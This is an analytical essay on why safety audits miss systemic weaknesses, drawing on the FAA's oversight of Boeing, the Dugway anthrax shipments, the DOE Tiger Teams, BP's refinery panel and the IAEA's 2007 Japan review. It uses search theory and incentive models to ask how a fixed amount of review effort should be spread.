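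After the accident, a special FAA audit found breaches in process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. In a letter to the agency, Senator Maria Cantwell (2024) noted that its 298 audits of Boeing and Spirit over the previous two years had not led to any enforcement action, and asked whether it had accepted corrections that left the root causes in place. Auditors who arrive after an accident look harder and have more reason to report what they find, so the contrast exaggerates the failings of the earlier audits. But the special audit found these problems in the same factories and the same kinds of work that the earlier audits had covered.

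### An assumption that the reviewer takes over

Reviewers always take some things for granted, usually because an earlier check is supposed to have settled them. The first time a supplier makes an aircraft part, Boeing requires a "first article inspection" to show that the production process can make the part as designed. If any characteristic of the part fails, the supplier has to correct the process and inspect again. Anyone who later examines a finished aircraft can treat a bad part as an exception.

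That assumption was wrong for the 787 fuselage. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that only one of seven fuselage sections had a completed first article inspection, and that neither Boeing nor the FAA had realised this. One supplier did its first such inspection on the 534th section it made. In 2014, a joint FAA and Boeing team noticed excessive gaps in the structure but did not consider them significant, because Boeing was correcting them before delivery. Boeing later had to suspend deliveries for nearly two years in total, and rework cost more than $5.8 billion.

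The only section with a completed first article inspection was also the only one with no reported manufacturing errors. This fits the idea that the inspections matter, although with seven sections there was a one-in-seven chance of such a match by coincidence. FAA inspectors were not required to review first article inspections, so a diligent inspector could check thousands of joints without asking whether anyone had shown that the process worked.

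The same type of mistake had more alarming results at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Dugway supplied other laboratories with anthrax spores for research after "inactivating" them, which means making them harmless while keeping the features researchers need. Staff exposed the spores to gamma radiation, tested samples for survivors and shipped the batches that passed. In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland found live bacteria in a shipment. GAO later reported that Dugway had made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors since 2004.

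A Defense Department review that summer found no single root cause. According to Inside Defense, staff appeared to have followed their protocols correctly, but the protocols were deficient in radiation dosing, testing for surviving spores and preventing contamination. An inspector who compared the work with the protocol would have found that they matched. That comparison would not have shown whether the protocol reliably killed the spores. Anyone who assumed it did would also have regarded the shipments as harmless and outside the controls on live anthrax.

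The laboratory's own test should have exposed the problem. *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research centre, describes the failure to detect anthrax that survived irradiation as the crucial misstep. When investigators tested the batches in the laboratory's inventory, more than half contained live anthrax, according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD’s Live Anthrax Incident ‘Will Never Happen Again’* (2015).

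A weak test can reassure people while providing very little information. Suppose that 50 of 100 irradiated batches contain live spores, and that the test detects them in only one contaminated batch in five and never raises a false alarm. It will reject ten batches and pass 90, of which 40 contain live spores. A batch that passes therefore has a 44% chance of containing live spores, down from 50% before the test. Yet the laboratory now has 90 satisfactory results on file, which an outside reviewer might count as evidence of good practice. Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that give assurance without good grounds for it.

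Overseers could not learn from similar failures elsewhere because they had not asked about them. Federal officials oversee work with anthrax and other dangerous pathogens through the Select Agent Program. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), the programme's incident reporting forms did not require a laboratory to identify an incident as incomplete inactivation. The programme counted ten such incidents between 2003 and 2015, while GAO identified 21 and concluded that the true total was unknown. A form that lists the expected kinds of incident has the same limitation as a list of hazards, since an overseer who relies on it will have trouble counting any other kind.

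It is less clear how far a weakness in the organisation caused the anthrax shipments. PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax* reports that an Army investigation criticised Dugway's leaders, and that one former commander had "minimized the severity of incidents" that should have led to stronger action. But the investigators did not conclusively link these management failings to the shipments. According to Federal News Network, they also pointed to a poor understanding among scientists generally of how to inactivate anthrax reliably. A comprehensive review might have identified the weak leadership and still accepted the inactivation protocol, because the reviewers would have learned their microbiology from the same scientific community. The Maryland laboratory exposed the problem by testing whether the contents of one shipment were dead, a far narrower check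 than any review of Dugway's management.

### How much of this is hindsight?

All these accounts were finished after something had gone wrong, when it was easy to see which question the reviewers should have asked. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents*, warns investigators against judging people with hindsight and proposes reconstructing why their decisions made sense at the time. The FAA inspectors' decisions made some sense because Boeing corrected the breaches they pointed out, the definition of "systemic" was vague, and they had no easy way to find earlier examples in the case system.

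Researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how well safety audits work. *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examines what investigators mean when they blame an accident on poor auditing, by analysing their claims about how things would have differed if the audit had been better. These claims help show what investigators think a good audit should do. They cannot show how often audits fail, because investigators seldom write about audits that were not followed by an accident.

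An invented example shows how misleading that selection can be. Suppose 900 plants have narrow reviews and 100 have comprehensive ones, and 1% of each group has a serious accident over ten years. Nine of the accidents will be at plants with narrow reviews and one at a plant with a comprehensive review. Someone who reads the ten accident reports will see narrow reviews in nine of them, although both groups were equally safe. All nine reports could correctly identify something the reviewers left out, because every narrow review leaves something out. If a narrow review led a plant to replace a failing valve in time, that review would not appear in any accident report.

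Before January 2024, Boeing's instruction on removing parts did not stand out much. The FAA handled nearly 1,100 cases of non-compliance at Boeing in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. Even if all 16 issues involving the instruction had arisen in those three years, they would have made up only about 1.5% of the total. Inspectors more often found problems with tool control and stray objects left in aircraft, and if one of those had caused an accident, investigators would have asked why nobody had concentrated on it.

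The objection that a problem is clear only in hindsight is weaker where someone recorded it beforehand. The inspector general had criticised the FAA's oversight of aircraft makers' suppliers in 2008, and the joint team from the FAA and Boeing repeated the concern in 2014. The FAA also had a reason to compare breaches without foreseeing a missing door plug, because its own policy required inspectors to treat repeated breaches more severely. Eighteen months before Discovery flew, the task group at NASA described the need to find other faulty assumptions. The objection is strongest for Dugway, where many scientists outside the laboratory also misunderstood what it took to kill the spores.

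Narrow scope alone does not explain the Boeing case. One of the 76 audits at Renton was comprehensive, and it did not name the instruction on removing parts either. The FAA's 2021 audit of the safety management system covered a very broad subject and found no breaches. Both audits missed the weakness, and covering more topics would not have helped an agency that could not connect the findings it already had.

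A narrow review can still find a systemic weakness, as the Department of Energy's assessors did when they examined only how contractors corrected known problems. At Boeing, a reviewer with an equally narrow brief could have read the 16 compliance issues together and asked why the same instruction kept failing.

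## Do comprehensive reviews do better?

Examining every topic at once is the obvious way to find weaknesses that fall between topics. The US Department of Energy tried this at its nuclear sites from 1989. BP's panel did the same at the company's refineries, and an international team did so with Japan's nuclear regulator less than four years before the Fukushima disaster. These reviews found management faults that a narrow inspection would probably have missed, but they did not ensure that anyone corrected them. The team in Japan also gave little attention to two of the matters that later proved most important.

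### Thirty-five sites and 8,715 findings

In 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant in Colorado, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. James Watkins, the Secretary of Energy and a retired admiral, responded by sending teams of experts to look for violations at sites across the department, according to *When Tiger Teams prowled*, an account from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The "Tiger Teams" were drawn from the department and its contractors, but they reported to Watkins, not to the site managers.

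Separate teams assessed all 35 of the department's major facilities between June 1989 and July 1992, normally spending four to six weeks at each, according to GAO's *Corrective Actions on Tiger Teams' Findings Progressing Slower Than Planned* (1993). They had to determine whether each site complied with environmental, safety and health rules, what caused any failures, and whether its managers had a working system for finding problems themselves. The teams reported 8,715 findings, about 250 per site. Some were as specific as hazardous waste stored in rusted and dented drums, while others concerned poor planning, outdated procedures or a lack of formal training.

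The general findings are the best argument for such a broad review. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Tiger Team Assessments Seventeen through Thirty-Five* (1992) grouped the findings from the last 19 sites to see which problems recurred. Fifteen of the 19 sites had not properly built environmental, safety and health needs into their planning. Almost two-thirds had no formal process for identifying root causes, trends and lessons, and about one-third had faults in how they corrected known problems. A review of fire protection alone could not have shown that sites across the department so commonly had trouble correcting known problems.

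However, the teams mainly checked sites against written rules, and many of their findings were about written programmes. Of the 165 key safety and health concerns at those 19 sites, 62 involved missing, deficient or ineffective programmes and their documents. A missing procedure can be dangerous, but writing one does not make people follow it, as OSHA found at refineries.

GAO also noted that the department and its contractors already knew about many of the problems the teams found, and had planned or begun to correct some of them. For the problems already known, the teams added pressure to act but no new information.

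A list of 250 findings is hard to use if managers cannot tell which ones could kill someone. The teams graded their safety and health concerns by seriousness, and between 4% and 9% fell into the two most serious categories, depending on which of the department's programme offices ran the sites. The department was slower to set its own priorities. A few years later, GAO found that the department's laboratories had to treat every environmental requirement as equally important, so nobody could be sure that they dealt with the most pressing ones first.

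The number of findings at a site is a poor guide to its danger. The department's analysts warned against comparing sites by counting, because a site with no programme might receive one concern, while a site whose new programme lacked three elements might receive three. Rocky Flats, which the FBI had raided, received 95 findings, compared with 413 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

### More findings than the sites could fix

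By 31 March 1992 Watkins had approved correction plans for 23 sites, covering 5,088 findings, and the sites had completed work on 40% of the findings. That figure understates their progress, because some of the plans were only weeks old. A fairer measure uses only the 3,017 findings that the sites had originally promised to deal with by that date. They had missed the deadline on 44% of those.

Officials blamed a shortage of resources, optimistic deadlines and a failure to foresee how much work the corrections would take. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois had planned to deal with most of its 298 findings in one year, although such work can take up to seven years.

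A correction that a site recorded as complete was not always adequate. Department officials had verified and closed only 1,314 of the 2,048 completed cases. They had sent 126 back to contractors, most often because the contractor had not addressed the root cause or done enough to justify closing the case. Until August 1992, after the last site visit, not all the programme offices had procedures for deciding who should check a correction and what evidence to require. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state, the department's field office closed cases that it was responsible for correcting, with no independent check.

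The department began sending smaller teams back to the sites in October 1991. After five of these follow-up assessments, Watkins concluded that serious deficiencies remained in the correction of known problems, the sites' self-assessments and the department's internal oversight. The Tiger Teams had found that problems were poorly corrected, and the department then used the same weak process to handle thousands of their findings.

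Correcting the deficiencies at Oak Ridge was also expensive. ORNL puts the estimated cost at $1 billion, probably for three neighbouring sites together. That figure covers the repairs, not the review, and existing rules would have required the department to pay for much of it anyway. Researchers objected that the cost and disruption took too much from their work, but Watkins did not give way. Laboratory staff worked through some nights to finish the documents, and the laboratory hired more technical editors to meet the demand.

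Tom Row, who coordinated the site's preparations, believed that the Tiger Teams had changed its culture. He was a participant looking back after almost three decades, so his opinion is weak evidence of a lasting effect. He also gave a more concrete example. Before the team arrived, his own auditors found a laboratory full of instruments that nobody had calibrated as required. Its staff resisted, but Row's group took the matter to senior managers, and technicians soon came to calibrate the instruments. The laboratory then passed its inspection. The threat of a review had led the site to fix the problem in advance, but it also meant that the reviewers saw the site at its best.

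### Why a falling injury rate misled BP

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel examined higher levels of management than a site inspection normally reaches. BP's board asked the panel to judge how effectively the company's North American management oversaw safety at the refineries (U.S. Department of Energy, 2007). Its 11 members included Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, and Frank Bowman, a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

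The panel's main conclusion concerned personal safety, which means preventing falls, cuts, vehicle accidents and similar injuries to individual workers, and process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials from leaking, burning or exploding. The panel found that BP had emphasised personal safety and greatly reduced its injury rates, but had taken this improvement as a sign that process safety was also acceptable, CBS News reported. It also found that BP had not provided effective leadership on process safety or established it as a core value at all five refineries, according to EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007).

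The mistake is easy to make because ordinary injuries are much more common. Suppose a refinery records 40 injuries in a year, 38 from falls, tools and vehicles and two from small leaks or fires. Over the next few years, its managers halve the first group to 19, while injuries from leaks and fires double to four. The total falls by more than 40%, from 40 to 23, although the refinery has become worse at containing its chemicals. Managers who receive bonuses or praise for the total have little reason to look at the part that is growing. A leak that injures nobody would not appear in the figures, even if it could have destroyed the unit.

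There is good reason to trust the panel's diagnosis. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, described the panel's work as thorough, independent and credible, although BP had paid for it (Merritt, in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*). The board, which investigated the causes of the explosion, later concluded that organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP had led to the disaster. Its conclusion was not entirely independent of the panel's, since the board had the panel's report before it finished its own.

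It is less certain that the same panel would have reached the same conclusion before the explosion. Its members knew that 15 people had just died at a refinery with a good injury record, and the Chemical Safety Board had given them a list of subjects to cover. A panel appointed in 2004 could have consulted the same documents and employees, but it would have had much less reason to doubt the injury rate, and managers who thought the rate showed they were doing well might have cooperated less.

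The panel tried to prevent its findings from being forgotten. One of its ten recommendations was that an independent monitor report to BP's board for five years. This gave someone outside the refineries' management the job of following up on the other nine. The Tiger Team programme had no one in that role during its first two years.

Even this review did not cover drilling, which was outside the panel's remit. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers. The panel had not overlooked anything it was supposed to examine, but it had also given BP's directors no assurance about drilling.

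### Six days in Japan

In June 2007 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, sent a team to review Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). The team was to review Japan's entire regulatory framework for nuclear power reactors, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007). The review covered eight areas, including legislation, licensing, inspection and NISA's own management, but it left out radiation protection, and the report had no separate section on emergency preparedness.

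Ten senior regulators from nine countries carried out the review, with support from IAEA staff. They read documents and a self-assessment supplied by NISA, and a smaller group made a preparatory visit in February. During the six-day main visit, the team interviewed officials, visited other organisations and a nuclear plant, and watched an inspection. NISA and the two bodies that worked most closely with it had about 920 people working on nuclear safety. The team had about 60 expert-days on the main visit to examine their work, fewer than British regulators spent at a single refinery in a year. The IAEA itself described these missions as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a means of mutual learning.

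IAEA standards required a regulator to be effectively independent of any organisation that promoted nuclear power. NISA was attached to the government's energy agency and belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, both of which promoted nuclear energy. The team still judged that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency, noting that the law required the minister to put safety first if safety and promotion conflicted. It suggested only that future legislation could reflect NISA's independence more clearly.

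The Fukushima accident began in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut the power needed to cool the plant's reactors. A new IAEA team visited in May and called for regulatory independence and clear roles "in all circumstances", according to The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011). The 2007 team had told Japan to clarify how NISA and another safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, divided their work, but it had accepted the arrangement that the 2011 team found inadequate. The newspaper therefore overstated the earlier mission's foresight when it wrote that the IAEA had given Japan the same advice in 2007.

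The 2007 team also noticed that Japan had no legal rules on accidents more severe than the plants were designed to withstand, the kind that later happened at Fukushima. The authorities considered the plants safe enough because of their preventive measures. NISA had strongly urged the companies to prepare for severe accidents, but their preparations were voluntary. The team recorded the lack of rules in its discussion of licensing but did not include it among its five high-priority matters, most of which concerned how NISA was run, such as its staffing, management system and relations with industry.

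Some of the team's other observations now look shrewd. It found that Japanese regulators had focused more on hardware than on human and organisational causes of accidents. It warned that rotating staff every two or three years, together with a planned 5% cut in government posts, could make it harder to keep regulation effective. It also recommended better training for inspectors, including in how plants were run.

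Japan did not act on all of this. In January 2016, another IAEA mission criticised Japanese inspections. Masakazu Shima, a regulator who had assisted that mission, said that the 2007 mission had raised the issue too and that Japan had never taken action, according to the Associated Press's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). The IAEA could advise governments that invited it but could not make them follow its advice.

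The accident led to the separation that the 2007 team had not thought necessary. In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent body with more powers (World Nuclear News, *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator*). The 2016 mission reviewed the new authority over 13 days and had a much wider scope, which included research reactors, radioactive waste and emergency preparedness (IAEA, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan*, 2016). *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, which the IAEA later wrote for its study of the Fukushima accident, notes that the 2007 mission had commended Japan for updating its legal framework in response to earlier incidents. Japan had indeed reformed its laws after accidents in 1999 and later, but those reforms had the same weakness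 as any list of hazards drawn from past accidents.

### Can anyone measure whether a safety programme works?

A comprehensive review is supposed to judge whether the whole programme is effective, which would be easier with a reliable measure of effectiveness. The most convenient numbers do not provide one. BP's injury rate measured something real, but not the effectiveness of the whole programme. The number of findings depends on how reviewers group their observations. The IAEA gave the same warning as the Department of Energy when it told readers not to compare countries by the number of recommendations they had received.

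The proportion of findings that a site has closed is a slightly better measure, because it reflects what the site did after the review. But it gives minor and serious findings equal weight. A site with 90 minor findings and 10 serious ones can close only the minor ones and report 90% completion without making a catastrophe any less likely.

A finding may also be closed while the original problem remains. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2022) followed up on 18 reports about Los Alamos and Savannah River that the Department of Energy's independent assessors issued between fiscal years 2016 and 2019. For nine of them, the corrective actions had not fully addressed the findings or deficiencies. Two sites cannot represent the whole department, but the same problem had appeared almost 30 years earlier, when contractors submitted corrections that did not address root causes.

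Another approach is to survey employees about safety culture, for example by asking whether they feel free to report a hazard or whether managers put production first. Employees often know things that do not appear in documents. But to show that the answers measure safety, researchers have to compare them with another measure of safety. Serious accidents are too rare for this, so researchers can use events that might lead to an accident, such as leaks or unplanned shutdowns.

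Even then, most hazardous industries have too few plants for a precise answer. If researchers compare survey scores with later shutdowns at *n* plants, they can rule out chance at the usual 95% level only when the correlation is larger than roughly 2/√*n* in either direction. With 60 plants, the threshold is about 0.26. That correlation would account for only about 7% of the variation in shutdowns between plants, so a good score would be weak evidence that a particular plant will avoid them.

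Staff surveyed at the end of a plant's bad year may give gloomy answers because of that year's trouble. The correlation would then look impressive without helping to predict the next bad year. Researchers can reduce this problem by surveying first and counting events afterwards, but a poorly managed plant might still have both unhappy staff and frequent shutdowns for reasons the survey did not ask about. Managers also have a reason to coach their staff once they know that a score affects their pay or their licence.

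One function is easier to measure than a whole programme. The Department of Energy did this when it reviewed how nine contractors corrected known problems. A reviewer could go further by returning a year later and counting how many of the corrected problems had recurred. A site would find it hard to improve that count just by writing another procedure, though the count would not show whether the site was safe.

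### When a wider scope would have helped

We can check whether a review failed for lack of breadth by seeing whether it covered the subject that mattered. In Japan, NISA's independence and severe accidents were both within the team's scope, and its members wrote about both. Adding topics would have left them less time for these two. They needed to test the claims they had been given, for instance by looking for cases in which NISA had overruled the ministry, or by asking what each company had done voluntarily to prepare for a loss of all power.

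Drilling at BP is closer to a real case of too narrow a scope, because the directors had no equivalent review of that part of the business. The same is true of emergency preparedness in Japan, which the 2007 mission did not review as a separate subject. Reviewing the agreed topics more carefully would not have filled these gaps.

Authority explains some of the difference between the cases, but less than one might expect. The IAEA could only advise, and Japan left its criticism of inspections unanswered for years. Watkins could order sites to act and could refuse to listen to complaints, but the sites still missed 44% of their deadlines. He didn't have enough people and money to carry out the work, or a consistent way to check it.

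A wider scope would have made things worse for the Tiger Teams. They had already produced more findings than the sites could correct on time, and more than 700 corrections that the sites considered complete were still waiting for department officials to verify and close them. An expert who spent another month looking for new problems would have added to both backlogs, when they could have spent that month checking whether the most dangerous existing problems had been fixed.

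## How should a fixed amount of reviewing effort be spread?

Reviewers usually have to divide up their time before they know where the problems are. Suppose a team has 20 weeks and ten areas it could examine at a plant, such as relief valves, alarms, training and incident investigation. It could spend ten weeks on each of two areas, two weeks on all ten, or something in between. These plans can be compared using search theory, a branch of mathematics that grew out of hunting submarines. The review examples below use only illustrative inputs, because nobody has measured how often each area of a real plant has a serious weakness or how quickly reviewers find one, but they can still show what the choice depends on.

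### Spending each week where it finds most

According to Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986), the field began during the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman and his colleagues worked on anti-submarine warfare for the US Navy. In *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953), Koopman generalized the problem to dividing a limited effort between two related tasks to get the best overall result.

Koopman's usual assumption was that searching has diminishing returns. Applied to a review, it means that if an area has a serious weakness, *t* weeks of work will find it with probability

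1 − e^(−*t*/5)

The 5 sets how quickly reviewers find the weakness. With this value, they have a 33% chance of finding it within two weeks, 63% within five and 86% within ten.

Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that area *i* has a serious weakness, and *t*ᵢ the number of weeks spent there. If each area has at most one such weakness, the average number found is the sum over all ten areas of

*p*ᵢ(1 − e^(−*t*ᵢ/5))

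and the team wants to make this sum as large as possible with 20 weeks in all. A little more time in area *i* adds to the sum at a rate of (*p*ᵢ/5)e^(−*t*ᵢ/5) per week, which falls as the weeks go by. If one area has a higher rate than another, the team will find more by moving time towards it. In the best plan, therefore, every area under review has the same rate when time runs out, and any area left out would have started at a rate no higher than that. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, gives the equivalent rule for a search at sea, in which some regions are too unpromising to deserve any effort.

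Suppose two areas are named hazards, each with a 0.4 chance of a serious weakness, and the other eight areas each have a 0.05 chance. If the team puts all its time into the two named hazards, it finds 0.69 weaknesses on average, compared with 0.40 if it spreads its time evenly. Focusing is the best possible plan here, but only just, because after ten weeks on a named hazard, the remaining chance of an undiscovered weakness there is 0.4 × e^(−2), or 0.054, slightly more than the 0.05 in an area nobody has looked at. With 21 weeks in total, the team should spend some of its time on the other eight areas.

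In searches at sea, the best way to spread effort also depends on where the object is likely to be. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) compares three ways to use enough effort to cover half of an area once. If the object is equally likely to be anywhere, a thin search of the whole area succeeds 47% of the time, a normal search of half of it 39.5%, and an intensive search of a third 31%. Even a moderate clue to the object's location removes the advantage of searching the whole area. If there is a 50% chance that the object is in a central square taking up 36% of the area, the success rates are 47%, 48% and 43%, respectively.

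The team doesn't have to commit all 20 weeks at the start. The U.S. Coast Guard explains that a series of small searches for a single lost object can do as well as one large search, if searchers update the probabilities after each search and plan the next accordingly. Reviewers looking for several weaknesses can do better by working in stages than by committing all their time at once, because finding one weakness early frees the remaining time for other areas.

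### When the list of hazards is wrong

The case for focusing depends on the assumption that each of the other eight areas has only a 0.05 chance of a serious weakness. Suppose the chance is 0.2 instead, perhaps because whoever drew up the list of hazards was thinking of the last accident. Two deep reviews still find 0.69 weaknesses on average, since nothing has changed in the areas they cover, but an even spread now finds 0.79. The best plan finds 0.86, with about 4.8 weeks on each named hazard and 1.3 weeks on each other area. The named hazards get more time because each is still twice as likely to have a weakness as any other area.

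A team that focuses entirely on the two hazards won't find out if this is a mistake, because its results would look the same whether the other areas are at 0.05 or 0.2. If those are the only two possibilities, spending no time elsewhere is the best plan only if the team is more than 97% sure of the lower figure. Even so, small doubts justify only small changes. A team that is 90% sure should give each of the other areas about one working day. A team that thinks the two figures equally likely should give each about four days, which would raise the average number found from 0.69 to 0.74.

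Sometimes reviewers should skip the most suspicious area. Richardson describes searches in which the searcher can succeed either by finding the object or by correctly guessing its location at the end. In many such cases, the best plan is to search everywhere except the most likely place and, if the search fails, to guess that the object is there. If a plant's managers already accept that its alarms are bad and will replace them anyway, reviewers can learn more by looking at something else. The Tiger Teams at the Department of Energy's sites used some of their time to report problems the sites already knew about.

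### Recognising a weakness from small signs

So far each weakness has belonged to one area. Suppose there is also a systemic weakness, such as a habit of marking problems as resolved without fixing their causes, which leaves traces in five of the ten areas. Reviewers find each trace as quickly as they find any other weakness, and recognise the pattern once they have found traces in two areas.

If the traces are no more likely to be in the named hazards than anywhere else, two deep reviews have a 17% chance of identifying the systemic weakness. Making them deeper would help little, because there is only a 22% chance that both areas contain a trace. Ten shallow reviews miss most of the individual traces, but they need to find only two of the five, and they have a 53% chance of identifying the weakness. The plan that gave the named hazards extra time does nearly as well.

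| Plan for 20 weeks | Weaknesses found if other areas are at 0.05 | Weaknesses found if other areas are at 0.2 | Chance of recognising the systemic weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks on each named hazard | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 2 weeks on every area | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 4.8 weeks on each named hazard, 1.3 on each other area | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The uneven spread always does nearly as well as the best of the three plans, so it is attractive to a team that does not trust its list. But the last column depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the team compares its notes from all ten areas, which was nobody's job in the Federal Aviation Administration's audits of Boeing. The second is that reviewers have no idea where the traces are. If they knew that both named hazards contained a trace, two deep reviews would give them a 0.75 probability of recognising the pattern,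 and focusing would be better than spreading.

### When to announce the scope

Unlike a lost object, a company under review may respond by preparing the areas it expects reviewers to examine, so the team also has to decide whether to announce which areas it has chosen. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) analyses a similar question in education, where teachers may neglect whatever will not be in an exam. The answer depends on how much effort it takes to learn the material and to test it.

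He begins an earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), with police on a road. There are *Z* miles of road and *G* police officers, each of whom can patrol one mile. A driver gains *V* from speeding on a mile and pays a fine *K* if caught. If the police keep their positions secret, the expected fine per mile is *KG*/*Z*. Drivers speed everywhere if this is less than *V* and nowhere if it is more. If the police announce their positions, drivers obey the law on the *G* patrolled miles, provided that *K* exceeds *V*, and speed on the rest. Announcing therefore deters more speeding when

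*KG*/*Z* < *V* < *K*

Suppose a review team can examine two of a company's ten areas, finds every breach in the areas it examines, and each breach it finds costs the company $4 million. If the team picks the two areas at random and keeps its choice secret, the company expects to lose $0.8 million for each area where it breaks the rules. If compliance costs $0.5 million per area, the company will comply in all ten, and announcing the two areas would let it neglect the other eight. If compliance costs $1 million per area, the company will not comply anywhere if the choice is secret, but the team can at least secure compliance in two areas by naming them.

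The team can do better than either by announcing that it will draw two areas at random from a list of seven. The expected loss for each listed area is then $1.14 million, so the company complies in all seven. Lazear allows for intermediate solutions like this, where people know the range of possible questions but not which ones will be asked. If the team could review three areas, it would not need a list, because drawing three at random from all ten would make the expected loss $1.2 million for each area.

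Judging overseers by their number of findings can favor the policy that prevents fewer breaches. When compliance costs $1 million, a secret choice of two areas leaves ten breaches, and the team finds two. If the team announces the two areas, only eight breaches remain and it finds none. Lazear makes the same point about tax audits, where secrecy can bring in more money from fines while deterring less fraud.

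Concentrated pressure can also work if its timing is unpredictable. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police trying to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of unusually intense enforcement. An overseer with too few staff to put effective pressure on every plant all year might likewise do more good with an intensive campaign at a few plants chosen at random.

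If reviewers keep their plans secret but always choose the same topics, companies will work out what to expect. Lazear cites research by Daniel Koretz and colleagues on pupils who moved from one standardised test to another covering similar material. The pupils' scores fell at first and recovered as the new test became familiar, but by then they did worse on the old one. Lazear also notes that higher stakes give people more reason to find out what will be tested. OSHA's changing list of refinery questions was therefore a sensible precaution, although headquarters chose the questions by judgement rather than at random.

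### Work that no reviewer can measure

Random selection only helps with topics reviewers can assess. In Lazear's view, the main problem in basic schooling is material that examiners could test but don't. For example, a test may always ask about regular polygons and never about irregular ones. Alarms and relief valves are similar, because a reviewer who can check one can learn to check the other. Whether managers welcome bad news is much harder to test, and selecting that topic at random doesn't make it easier.

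Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study what happens when an employer can measure only part of the work. Their worker divides effort between several tasks, and rewarding one can draw effort away from the others. In the simplest case there is one task that the employer measures perfectly and another that it cannot measure at all. The best reward for each extra unit of measured work is then

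*B*₁ − *dB*₂

where *B*₁ is the value of an extra unit of measured work, *B*₂ is the value of an extra unit of unmeasured work, and *d* is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces.

Suppose an extra hour on the areas under review is worth 1, an extra hour on other work is worth 0.8, and each hour added to the reviewed areas takes half an hour from other work. The best reward for work on the reviewed areas is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the employer should still encourage it, but less than its value alone would suggest. If an hour of other work is worth 3, the best reward is −0.5, and any pressure to do more work on the reviewed areas makes things worse.

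Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home renovation rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can easily measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how carefully the builder works. If the job is worthless without some care and the builder can shift attention freely between speed and care, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus. This assumes that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without one. An overseer who made the same assumption about a company could still inspect relief valves, but might use the results to decide what to ask next rather than attach a large penalty to them.

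Displacement can make a review look more successful than it is. In the earlier example, the chance of a weakness was 0.4 in each of the two named hazards and 0.05 in each of the eight other areas. Suppose the company hears that the team will review only the named hazards and moves staff to them, which halves the chance of a weakness in each to 0.2 but doubles it in each other area to 0.1. The average number of weaknesses is still 1.2. Successive reports would suggest an improvement because the team now finds an average of 0.35 weaknesses, half as many as before, but it misses 0.85, up from 0.51.

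Whether this happens depends on *d*, which can also be negative. For example, preparing for one inspection might teach a maintenance team habits that it uses everywhere, in which case stronger pressure on the measured work is better. Mendeloff and Gray found that penalties reduced injuries not covered by any OSHA standard, which is some evidence for this, at least for smaller plants. A company can also reduce displacement by giving the two kinds of work to different people, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, so that preparing for a review doesn't take staff away from fixing the alarms.

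### What the simple model leaves out

The allocation model counts every serious weakness equally, but a review team can easily correct this by multiplying each area's probability by the harm a weakness there could cause. Iida (1984) studies a similar problem, in which finding the object of a search is worth more in some places than in others. If one of the eight areas at 0.05 could cause ten times as much harm as the others, its weight becomes 0.5. It should then receive 7.4 of the 20 weeks, more than either named hazard. Estimating the harm is harder, especially for an accident that has never happened.

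Weaknesses in different areas may also have a common cause, such as a poor maintenance contractor who works in all of them. Finding one weakness would then make the contractor's other areas more suspect, but a team that had committed every week in advance couldn't use that information to decide where to look next. A common cause doesn't change the average number of weaknesses found by a fixed plan, because that number is the sum of the averages for each area, whether or not the weaknesses are related.

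Concealment is a more serious problem, because the rule can reward it. In the case where the other eight areas are at 0.2, suppose the company hides its records on one named hazard so well that the 5 in the formula becomes 20 there. Early work in that area then finds so little that the best plan gives it no time, so reviewers who followed the rule mechanically would skip the area the company was hiding. They should treat unexplained difficulty in getting records as a reason to raise their estimate of *p*ᵢ. Stronger penalties may also increase concealment. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes research by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt which found that unscrupulous teachers may become more likely to change pupils' answers or obtain the exam beforehand as the rewards for high test scores grow.

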